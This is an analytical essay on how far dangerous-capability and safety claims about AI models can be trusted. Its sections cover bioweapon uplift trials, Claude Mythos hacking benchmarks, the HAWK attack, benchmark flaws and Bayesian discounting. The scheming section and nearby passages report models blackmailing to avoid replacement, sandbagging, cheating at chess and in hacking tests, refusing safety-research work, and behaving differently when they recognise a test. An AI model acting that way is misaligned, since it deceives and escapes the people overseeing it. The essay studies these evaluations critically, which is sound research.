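By 2025, models were scoring very well on written biology tests. On one test of practical virology problems, the leading model did better than 94% of expert virologists, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether beginners could use that ability. They gave 57 people written and computer-based tasks from eight benchmarks. Some people had access to AI models and others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks where the two could be compared, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and may have had less time than the beginners. The models alone often scored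 higher than beginners using them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the question in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

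Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The trial was too small for such a rare outcome. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

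Their other results lean towards a modest benefit. The group with AI had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they saw how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

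Before the trial, biologists and skilled forecasters predicted in a survey that 27% of people with AI and 12% of people without it would complete the core tasks. That would be about 21 of the 77 people with AI, but four completed them. They overestimated both groups, so they mostly misjudged how hard the work was. Their prediction that AI would roughly double the success rate is within the trial's margin of error.

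The laboratory and written studies used models from about the same time, but their estimates differ greatly. Although the studies measure different things, a fourfold gain is well outside the range Hong and colleagues found for laboratory tasks. Beginners may not know which question to ask or notice when an answer is wrong, and both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A written virology test therefore seems a poor measure of how much a model helps a beginner in the laboratory.

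A real attempt would be harder in one respect, because the trial's participants had a stocked laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials. But the models date from mid-2025, and the participants were beginners with four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Anthropic's risk judgments in 2026

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

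In the system card published with Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model, Anthropic treated it as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, "with some uncertainty".

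The judgment on the lower threshold concerns models about a year newer than those in the laboratory trial, so the two don't contradict each other. The judgment is also partly a precaution. A company can sensibly treat a model as dangerous without proof when the evidence is unclear, but this makes the judgment hard to refute.

Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. MCNAIR's independent review of the Mythos 5.1 decision highlighted how much the decision depended on labor-intensive tests. Such tests tend to be small. In an earlier Anthropic trial, contractors in groups of eight to ten had up to two days to write a plan, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The trial compared people using Claude with people using only the internet, so it had the control group that the 2023 exercise lacked. But it measured planning on paper,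 where the later studies suggest AI helps most.

### Did Claude Mythos really leap ahead at hacking?

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it called a leap in the model's ability to find software flaws and to break in by exploiting known ones. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one scale. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics' comparisons of the two models were partly flawed because some of the published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Other scores came from benchmarks on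 which both models were near the maximum, so a large difference in ability could hardly show.

Epoch AI also had to correct for faulty tests. In one benchmark, models try to exploit 898 real flaws, but its creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of those flaws allow the required kind of attack. Epoch AI therefore set the maximum score at 65%, or about 584 flaws. A model that exploits 450 of them scores 50% on the original scale and 77% on the corrected one. The exact maximum made little difference to Epoch AI's conclusions.

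The claim about exploiting flaws has held up. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also found "significant improvement" on simulated multi-stage attacks. The journalist Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems, so the practical danger is less certain than the improvement in scores.

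The claim about finding flaws is harder to judge. At 21 large organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and people who search harder will find more flaws with any good tool.

The best-known counterexample is curl, a heavily inspected program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools. But several AI tools had already searched the code, so there may have been little left to find. Settling the question would require running older and newer models on the same unsearched code with the same budget. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably improved more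 by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

### The attack on HAWK

In the best-confirmed case of a dangerous capability in this section, Mythos Preview helped find an attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which prove that a message comes from its claimed sender. HAWK was designed to resist attacks from future quantum computers and was a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic announced the attack on July 28, 2026, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*.

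The attack halves HAWK's effective key strength and took 60 hours and about $100,000 to find, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a strength of 100 bits, for example, would reduce the work by a factor of about a million billion, from 2¹⁰⁰ steps to 2⁵⁰.

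Anthropic released code that should recover a secret key in under four hours on a large server. The code works only on the smallest version of HAWK, according to The Hacker News (2026), but anyone with such a server can run it and see whether it produces the key, without relying on a benchmark. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

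The same announcement described an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its type. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, but it targets a version with seven rounds of scrambling, and full AES uses at least ten. A cryptographer's post on Cryptography Engineering (2026) called the two results "very different in quality". Neither result affects systems in use.

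It is less clear how much of the work the model did alone. The Next Web says it discovered both attacks mostly autonomously, but Willison (2026) quotes some of the project's prompts, in which a researcher repeatedly told the model to aim higher. In one, the researcher complained that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve". A tester who accepted the model's first answer might have reported that it couldn't find new attacks.

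### A flawed benchmark in a safety framework

SWE-bench, the benchmark of software repairs, was used in safety assessments as well as in marketing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, had a category for models that can act autonomously. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the ability to complete software tasks without help was a key part of the category's "medium" risk level, and that SWE-bench was one of several tests it used to track that ability.

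The original benchmark understated what models could do. A score that is too low is bad publicity for a company selling a coding tool, but in a safety framework it gives false reassurance, because a model could cross a dangerous-capability threshold without anyone noticing.

OpenAI found this error itself and corrected it by screening the tasks. Because the framework used several tests, the low scores may never have changed a risk rating. The screened benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, didn't stay reliable for long. OpenAI's later audit found strict tests that lower scores and memorised answers that raise them. Other companies relied on the benchmark too, and one Anthropic system card lists its hard tasks among the tests of autonomy. OpenAI's screeners put only 45 tasks in their hardest group, so a score near 50% on that group has a standard error of about 7.5 points, even if every task is sound.

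Cheating can also make models look more capable than they are. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked for cheating sometimes tried prohibited shortcuts in hacking tests.

### Are models scheming?

Other claims concern what models tend to do rather than what they can do. Several research groups have reported that leading models "scheme" in experiments, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals that people did not intend. In one experiment, a model that was about to be replaced threatened to reveal an employee's affair. In another, models deliberately did badly on a test.

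Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many scientists took such moments as evidence of language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded and counted everything another chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longer "sentences" were mostly repeated requests for food. Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming relies too heavily on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and clear theories, and exaggerates its findings.

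In one widely repeated example, GPT-4 supposedly hired a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and lied to the worker about being blind. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the browsing, because the model couldn't. OpenAI never published the full prompts, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the researcher also encouraged the lie.

Summerfield and colleagues also criticise an experiment on "sandbagging", in which a model hides its ability. The researchers had told the model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did, as anyone would expect from a model that follows instructions. The critics do accept that OpenAI's o3 often cheated in a study of chess, since it tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games. But they object that the study's definition of cheating also included unexpected moves, which might simply have been bad chess.

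Researchers who run these experiments replied in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Aengus Lynch, who led the blackmail study, said the team had purposely closed off the model's other options to produce a shocking demonstration, but that the model could still have accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger, who also worked on the study, said the team had always made clear that it was a stress test, not normal use. On this view, the experiment shows only that a model can blackmail someone under pressure, and journalists are to blame for the stronger claim.

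Ryan Greenblatt objected to being grouped with weaker work. Greenblatt's study compared a model told that its answers would affect its training with one that was not told this, and Summerfield and colleagues praised that control. They had also said that their criticisms did not apply to every paper. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Mayne finds their recommendations hard to dispute and suspects that people mainly disagree about how much of the research deserves the criticism.

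Later experiments have addressed some of these complaints. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* tested models with and without a strong push to pursue their goal. More capable models schemed more often, but the rates varied greatly between tasks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the critics' own institute, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. It found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but two of the models often refused some of the work. A model that refuses has no opportunity to sabotage the work, so those trials are weak evidence of what it would do if it agreed.

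The experiments support the claim that models can scheme in situations built to provoke it. Whether they often scheme in ordinary use is still open. *Lessons from a Chimp* criticises the evidence for scheming but offers no evidence that scheming is rare.

### How a test can give false reassurance

A finding that a model is safe can be an artifact, just as a finding that it is highly capable can. Suppose a company will add stronger safeguards once a model can solve half of a set of hacking tasks. Its new model can solve 60%, but the scoring program wrongly rejects one in five correct solutions. The model therefore scores 48%, and the company does not add the safeguards.

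Weak elicitation has the same effect. Testers may give up when a model responds that a problem is impossible, as they could have done with HAWK, or they may allow too few attempts. In one set of hacking exercises, OpenAI counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts works. A model with an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt would solve 72% of such tasks, compared with 10% on a single attempt. The 72% figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the 10% figure if the first failure raises an alarm.

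In studies with human participants, the result also depends on how well the participants use the model. The beginners in Zhang and colleagues' study often did worse than the AI alone, so a test of beginners can underestimate what a more skilful user could achieve. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never showed it a picture of their work.

A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it. If a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of their trials, a tenth of the true rate. Running thousands more such trials would make them more confident in the wrong figure.

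It isn't clear how much current tests are distorted by models noticing that they are being tested. In one study, models could often tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations. Summerfield and colleagues point out that sorting transcripts on request is different from noticing that one is being tested. They compare such a model to a program that can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones but can't tell whether the computer it runs on is indoors.

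### Counting the verdicts

The table lists 12 claims from this section. Claims marked "danger" would raise concern if true, and those marked "reassurance" would lower it.

| Claim | Type | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots will make pandemic agents widely accessible (2023) | Danger | Open | No comparison with a search engine |
| Chatbots don't raise the risk of a biological attack (RAND, 2024) | Reassurance | Shrunk | The study covered only planning and could have missed a real gain |
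| Models can already guide users to biological weapons (RAND, 2025) | Danger | Open | The argument rests on examples |
| About 27% of beginners with AI will complete the core laboratory tasks | Danger | Overturned | 5.2% did |
| Mythos 5.1 can help people make known weapons | Danger | Open | The laboratory trial used older models |
| Mythos 5.1 can't replace the experts needed for new weapons | Reassurance | Open | Anthropic itself is uncertain |
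| Mythos Preview is a leap in exploiting flaws | Danger | Held up | About seven months ahead of trend |
| Mythos Preview is a leap in finding flaws | Danger | Open | Spending on searches rose at the same time |
| Claude found a serious weakness in HAWK | Danger | Held up | Working code, and the designers withdrew HAWK |
| GPT-4o can make only 16% of software repairs | Reassurance | Shrunk | It made 33.2% on the screened tasks |
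| GPT-4 hired and deceived a worker on its own | Danger | Shrunk | A researcher suggested the site and did the browsing |
| Leading models scheme in ordinary use | Danger | Open | Most experiments set out to provoke it |

Of the 12 claims, two held up, three were weakened, one was overturned and six remain unresolved. The sample is small and hand-picked, so these counts don't give a failure rate for dangerous-capability claims. The counts also depend on how the claims are divided and worded. For instance, combining the two claims about Mythos Preview's hacking would produce a single claim that partly held up.

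None of the three reassuring claims held up in full, but three is far too few to conclude that reassuring claims are less reliable than alarming ones. Both of the claims that held up concern computer security, where researchers can safely run an attack and see whether it works. Five of the six open claims concern biology or scheming in ordinary use, where nobody can run such a direct test. The claim about known weapons may also stay open because each new model arrives before anyone has finished a long trial of the last one.

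## How far should this history change trust in a new dangerous-capability claim?

People usually have to act on a dangerous-capability claim while it is still open, as six of the 12 claims just counted were. The history of inflated results suggests a simple argument for setting such claims aside:

1. Benchmark scores have often exaggerated what models can do.
2. The new claim rests on a benchmark score.
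3. People should therefore discount the claim.

Scores have often been too high, by anywhere from half a point to nearly the whole score, but some flaws, such as overly strict tests, lower scores. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 publications on the faults of benchmarks and warned against relying too heavily on benchmarks. They selected publications that were critical, so the review can't show how often a benchmark misleads.

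Some danger claims don't rest on scores. The evidence for the attack on HAWK, for example, is code that anyone with a large server can run. Scores can also support reassuring claims, as when a company calls a model safe because it scored below a threshold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model is. Anyone who discounts alarming scores for this reason should also discount reassuring ones.

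Even when both premises are true, the conclusion does not specify how large the discount should be. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, provides a way to calculate it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose 20% of new models have a certain dangerous capability. A test flags 90% of the models that have it and, because of leakage and other flaws, 30% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 180 of the 200 capable ones and 240 of the 800 others. The chance that a flagged model is capable is therefore

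180 / (180 + 240) = 43%.

The history of inflated results affects this calculation by raising the false-alarm rate we should assume. Someone who had never heard of contamination might have assumed a rate of 10% instead of 30%, which gives a 69% chance that the model has the capability. Learning the history lowers that to 43%, a large drop, but still more than twice the starting figure of 20%. A positive result would be uninformative only if the test flagged incapable models as often as capable ones.

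Now suppose an independent team checks the outcome directly, for instance by running an attack to see whether it works, and this cuts the false alarm rate to 3%. The new test flags 180 capable models and 24 others, so a flagged model has an 88% chance of being capable. If both tests flag a model and their errors are unrelated, the chance rises to 96%. A second test with the same flaw as the first would add much less.

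A negative result is less reassuring when testers put too little effort into eliciting the capability. When the original test catches 90% of capable models, it clears 20 capable models and 560 others, so a cleared model has a 3% chance of being capable. If weak elicitation lowers the catch rate to 60%, with scoring no worse, the test clears 80 capable models and the same 560 others, and the chance rises to 80 / (80 + 560) = 12.5%.

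Many safety tests send a model hundreds of dangerous requests and count the harmful replies. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a model would pass a benchmark of 520 requests, meaning it gave no harmful replies. A model that replies harmfully to one request in 100 would pass only 0.5% of the time, so a pass is strong evidence against a rate that high. A model with a rate of one in 1,000 would pass 59% of the time, and one with a rate of one in 10,000 would pass 95% of the time. These figures assume the requests are independent. Real benchmarks often contain many rewordings of the same request, which makes a pass even weaker evidence.

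### When are precautions worth the cost?

The right response to a 43% chance of danger depends on how harmful a missed danger would be compared with a false alarm, and the two are rarely equal. Kaur gives the standard rule, which is to release a model only if the expected harm from its being dangerous is no greater than the expected harm from a needless delay. At 43%, delay is the better choice if a missed danger would be more than 1.33 times as harmful as a false alarm. At 12.5%, a missed danger would have to be more than seven times as harmful.

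In practice there are more than two options. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that releasing a capable model without precautions causes $2 billion of harm on average. Safeguards cost $50 million and prevent 80% of the harm, while withholding the model costs $300 million and prevents all of it. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are then as follows:

| Chance that the model is capable | Release as it is | Add safeguards | Withhold |
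|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (cleared by a careful test) | 69 | 64 | 300 |
| 12.5% (cleared by a careless test) | 250 | 100 | 300 |
| 43% (flagged by the flawed test) | 857 | 221 | 300 |
| 88% (flagged by the better test) | 1,765 | 403 | 300 |

Safeguards have the lowest expected loss at any probability from about 3% to 62.5%. The flawed test is therefore enough to justify safeguards, but withholding the model requires the better test. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies made a similar choice in 2025, when they added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons.

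The alarm would be false for 57% of the models that the flawed test flags. Each false alarm would waste $50 million if the company adds safeguards, or $300 million if it withholds the model. Real precautions can also do harm that is harder to measure in dollars. Safeguards against biological misuse may block legitimate biologists, and withholding a hacking tool from criminals also keeps it from most defenders. Withholding a model also makes the claim about it harder to check. The computer scientist Cal Newport complained in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that outsiders couldn't easily tell how much better Mythos Preview was because Anthropic had kept it private.

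### Why past errors may be a poor guide

Most of the overturned results were claims about average accuracy, whereas many danger claims are only that a model can do something at all. Suppose, as in Kaur's figures, that a model gives one harmful reply to 520 requests. A rate of 1% would have produced about five, so the single reply favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of nearly seven. But if the claim is only that the model can give such a reply, one confirmed case is enough to establish it.

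*Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a test in which Anthropic had Mythos Preview attack a stand-in for the Firefox browser that lacked some important defences. The model fully succeeded 72% of the time, but almost always through the same two bugs, which developers have since fixed. Without those bugs it succeeded 4.4% of the time. That 16-fold drop greatly weakens the claim about how often the model succeeds, but 4.4% still shows that it could sometimes succeed in that setting. The missing defences are a more serious limitation, because the test didn't show that the model could break into an ordinary copy of Firefox.

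A single success is much weaker evidence for claims about biological weapons. Some beginners will succeed without AI, so showing that it helps requires comparing success rates with and without it. Five of the 76 people without AI completed the core tasks in the laboratory trial, so one success with AI would have been little evidence that it helped.

Because AI capabilities are growing, a claim that was false when a company made it could also become true before a critic proves that it was false. Summerfield and colleagues, although critical of many danger claims, cite a 2025 estimate that the length of task AI systems can complete on their own doubles every seven months. If that pace continued, a claim that overstated this length by a factor of two would come true in seven months, and one that overstated it by a factor of four in 14 months. The median flaw among the 15 documented machine learning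 cases took a year to surface.

Growth in model capability is a good reason to prepare early, but not to believe the claim now. Preparing early also requires a forecast with a date, because without one nobody can show that the warning was wrong. Better models may help more with some tasks than others, since beginners in a laboratory are also limited by their practical skill. Growth also weakens reassuring claims, because last year's test results are poor evidence about this year's models.

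### Motives to exaggerate and to play down

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction help AI companies attract investors, "intentional or not". Customers may assume that a technology capable of ending civilisation can also handle routine tasks such as email. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering enormous share offerings when he wrote this. He accepts that the risks may still be real.

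Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing such risks in 2013, before the company existed, and several employees have given up valuable shares to warn the public.

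This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but whose trainer was signalling the answers without knowing it. Worries about extinction also do little to help us judge whether a particular model can break into a particular browser.

Companies also have reasons to play down danger. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, point to Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and to the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote legal advice warning companies about putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court.

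An AI company may want customers to think its model is powerful and, at the same time, want regulators to think it is safe. A reader therefore can't tell from the company's incentives alone whether its claims overstate or understate what the model can do, but the incentives do make those claims weaker evidence. If a company would announce a dangerous leap 90% of the time whether or not one had happened, the announcement alone shouldn't change a reader's 20% estimate that one had. Evidence published with the announcement still could.

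### Which kinds of evidence have lasted?

The documented cases suggest a rough order, from weakest to strongest:

| Kind of evidence | How it has fared | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark score | Contamination and broken tests distorted both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro | Errors can raise or lower the score |
| Private test with fresh questions | New arithmetic problems confirmed the leading models' ability and exposed some weaker ones | Outsiders can't look for broken questions |
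| Controlled trial with people | The Swedish mammography trial confirmed that AI support finds more cancers | The trial may be too small, or the models may be out of date |
| Independent replication on new data | New photographs confirmed the progress on ImageNet | A team may repeat the original mistake |
| Directly verified outcome | HAWK's designers withdrew it, and Lean checked AI-written proofs | One success doesn't reveal the success rate or the amount of human help |

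The order of the rows is based on a small number of cases, and a careful example of one kind of evidence can be better than a careless example of the next. For instance, a large randomised trial is better evidence than a replication with 30 test questions. The last row can only support claims that a model can do something. No single outcome can verify that it can't, so a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability has to rely on the other kinds of evidence.

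*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) proposes that a new test is different enough from one in the training data if spotting the connection between them is harder than solving the new test. By that standard, changing a few names or lightly rewording a question doesn't make it fresh, since a model could recognise the original more easily than it could work out the answer.

### What should a company disclose?

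McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts to draw up a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, a company should state what result would show that a model has a dangerous capability, what result would rule it out, and whether it fixed these conditions beforehand. Without these conditions, a company can use almost any score to support the conclusion it wanted. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes companies for often publishing strong scores on dangerous tasks without explaining why those scores mean the model is safe.

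The standard also calls for a human baseline, the exact version of the model, the number of runs and the margin of error. Companies should say whether safeguards were active, because a refusal can look like a lack of capability. They should also report disagreements among the people who interpreted the results, and how long those people had before release. If a detail could help an attacker, a company can show it to an independent body, which then publishes a statement about it. The standard covers only reporting, so a company could follow it fully and still run a bad test.

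Small omissions can make a result hard to interpret. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which said that four of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't say how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the total could be anywhere from four to 20, and the rate users would experience could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%.

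Kaur suggests that testers show how hard they tried to elicit a capability by running the same procedure on a model known to have it. If they detect the capability only 60% of the time, a negative result is weak evidence that another model lacks it. Companies often have suitable models but almost never publish this detection rate. They should also publish failed attempts and any human help. Failed attempts don't invalidate a successful attack, but they show how hard it would be for an attacker to repeat it.

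To address contamination, Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". A company would publish its leakage checks, any requirements hidden in the tests, and a second score on the cleanest part of the benchmark, and would do the same for its private benchmarks. Anthropic has done some of this. According to *Against credulous AI hype*, it published a comparison showing that Mythos Preview's scores dropped considerably on the 20% of questions the model was least likely to have memorised.

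A company's disclosures won't help much if nobody can verify them, because the public still has to take the company's word. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends checking companies' claims through outside evaluation, citing the energy industry's internal records on climate change as a warning. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that outside evaluators may be unable to verify that a model is safe, and that a company has no obligation to listen to them.

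### Discount heavily or act early?

Newport thinks people should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone independent has checked them. The case for this is that companies keep presenting old abilities as new. Anthropic had already reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found more than 500 serious unknown flaws, before it reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands. On one security benchmark, the score rose from 66.6% to 83.1%, which Newport calls solid but incremental progress. (The same figures mean that the failure rate halved.)

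Summerfield and colleagues make a more careful case for scepticism. They want stricter standards because they think the risks may be serious. If researchers keep raising false alarms, they will find it harder to get attention for a real one.

Sceptical evidence needs the same scrutiny. Newport relied on an experiment in which small, cheap models found a flaw Anthropic had advertised. A reader pointed out that the experimenters had given the models the faulty piece of code, often with hints, whereas Mythos Preview had to search whole programs. The reader also said that Newport had counted this experiment twice, because another of his sources only repeated its results. Epoch AI later found that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws.

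Casper and colleagues argue that waiting for strong evidence is dangerous. Some harms are hard to study before they happen, and a long run without an accident can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each flight would complete nine safely 39% of the time. They also note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. The comparison is imperfect because there was already strong evidence against smoking when the industry asked for more, and many claims about AI don't yet have such evidence.

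Casper and colleagues separate rules that restrict what companies may do with AI from rules that make companies document it, such as requirements to register large models, report incidents and commission outside risk assessments. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone restrictions, but argue that it is a reason to introduce documentation rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Bommasani and several co-authors, whom they criticise, also reserve their high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies. The two sides still disagree about which policies those are, and Casper and colleagues may underestimate the burden of paperwork when they call it practically negligible.

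The harm from waiting also depends on how long the check takes. Epoch AI published its assessment of Mythos Preview about two months after Anthropic announced the model, so a reader who followed Newport's advice would not have waited long. In biology, the same reader might wait indefinitely, because developers keep releasing new models before anyone has finished a trial of the old ones.
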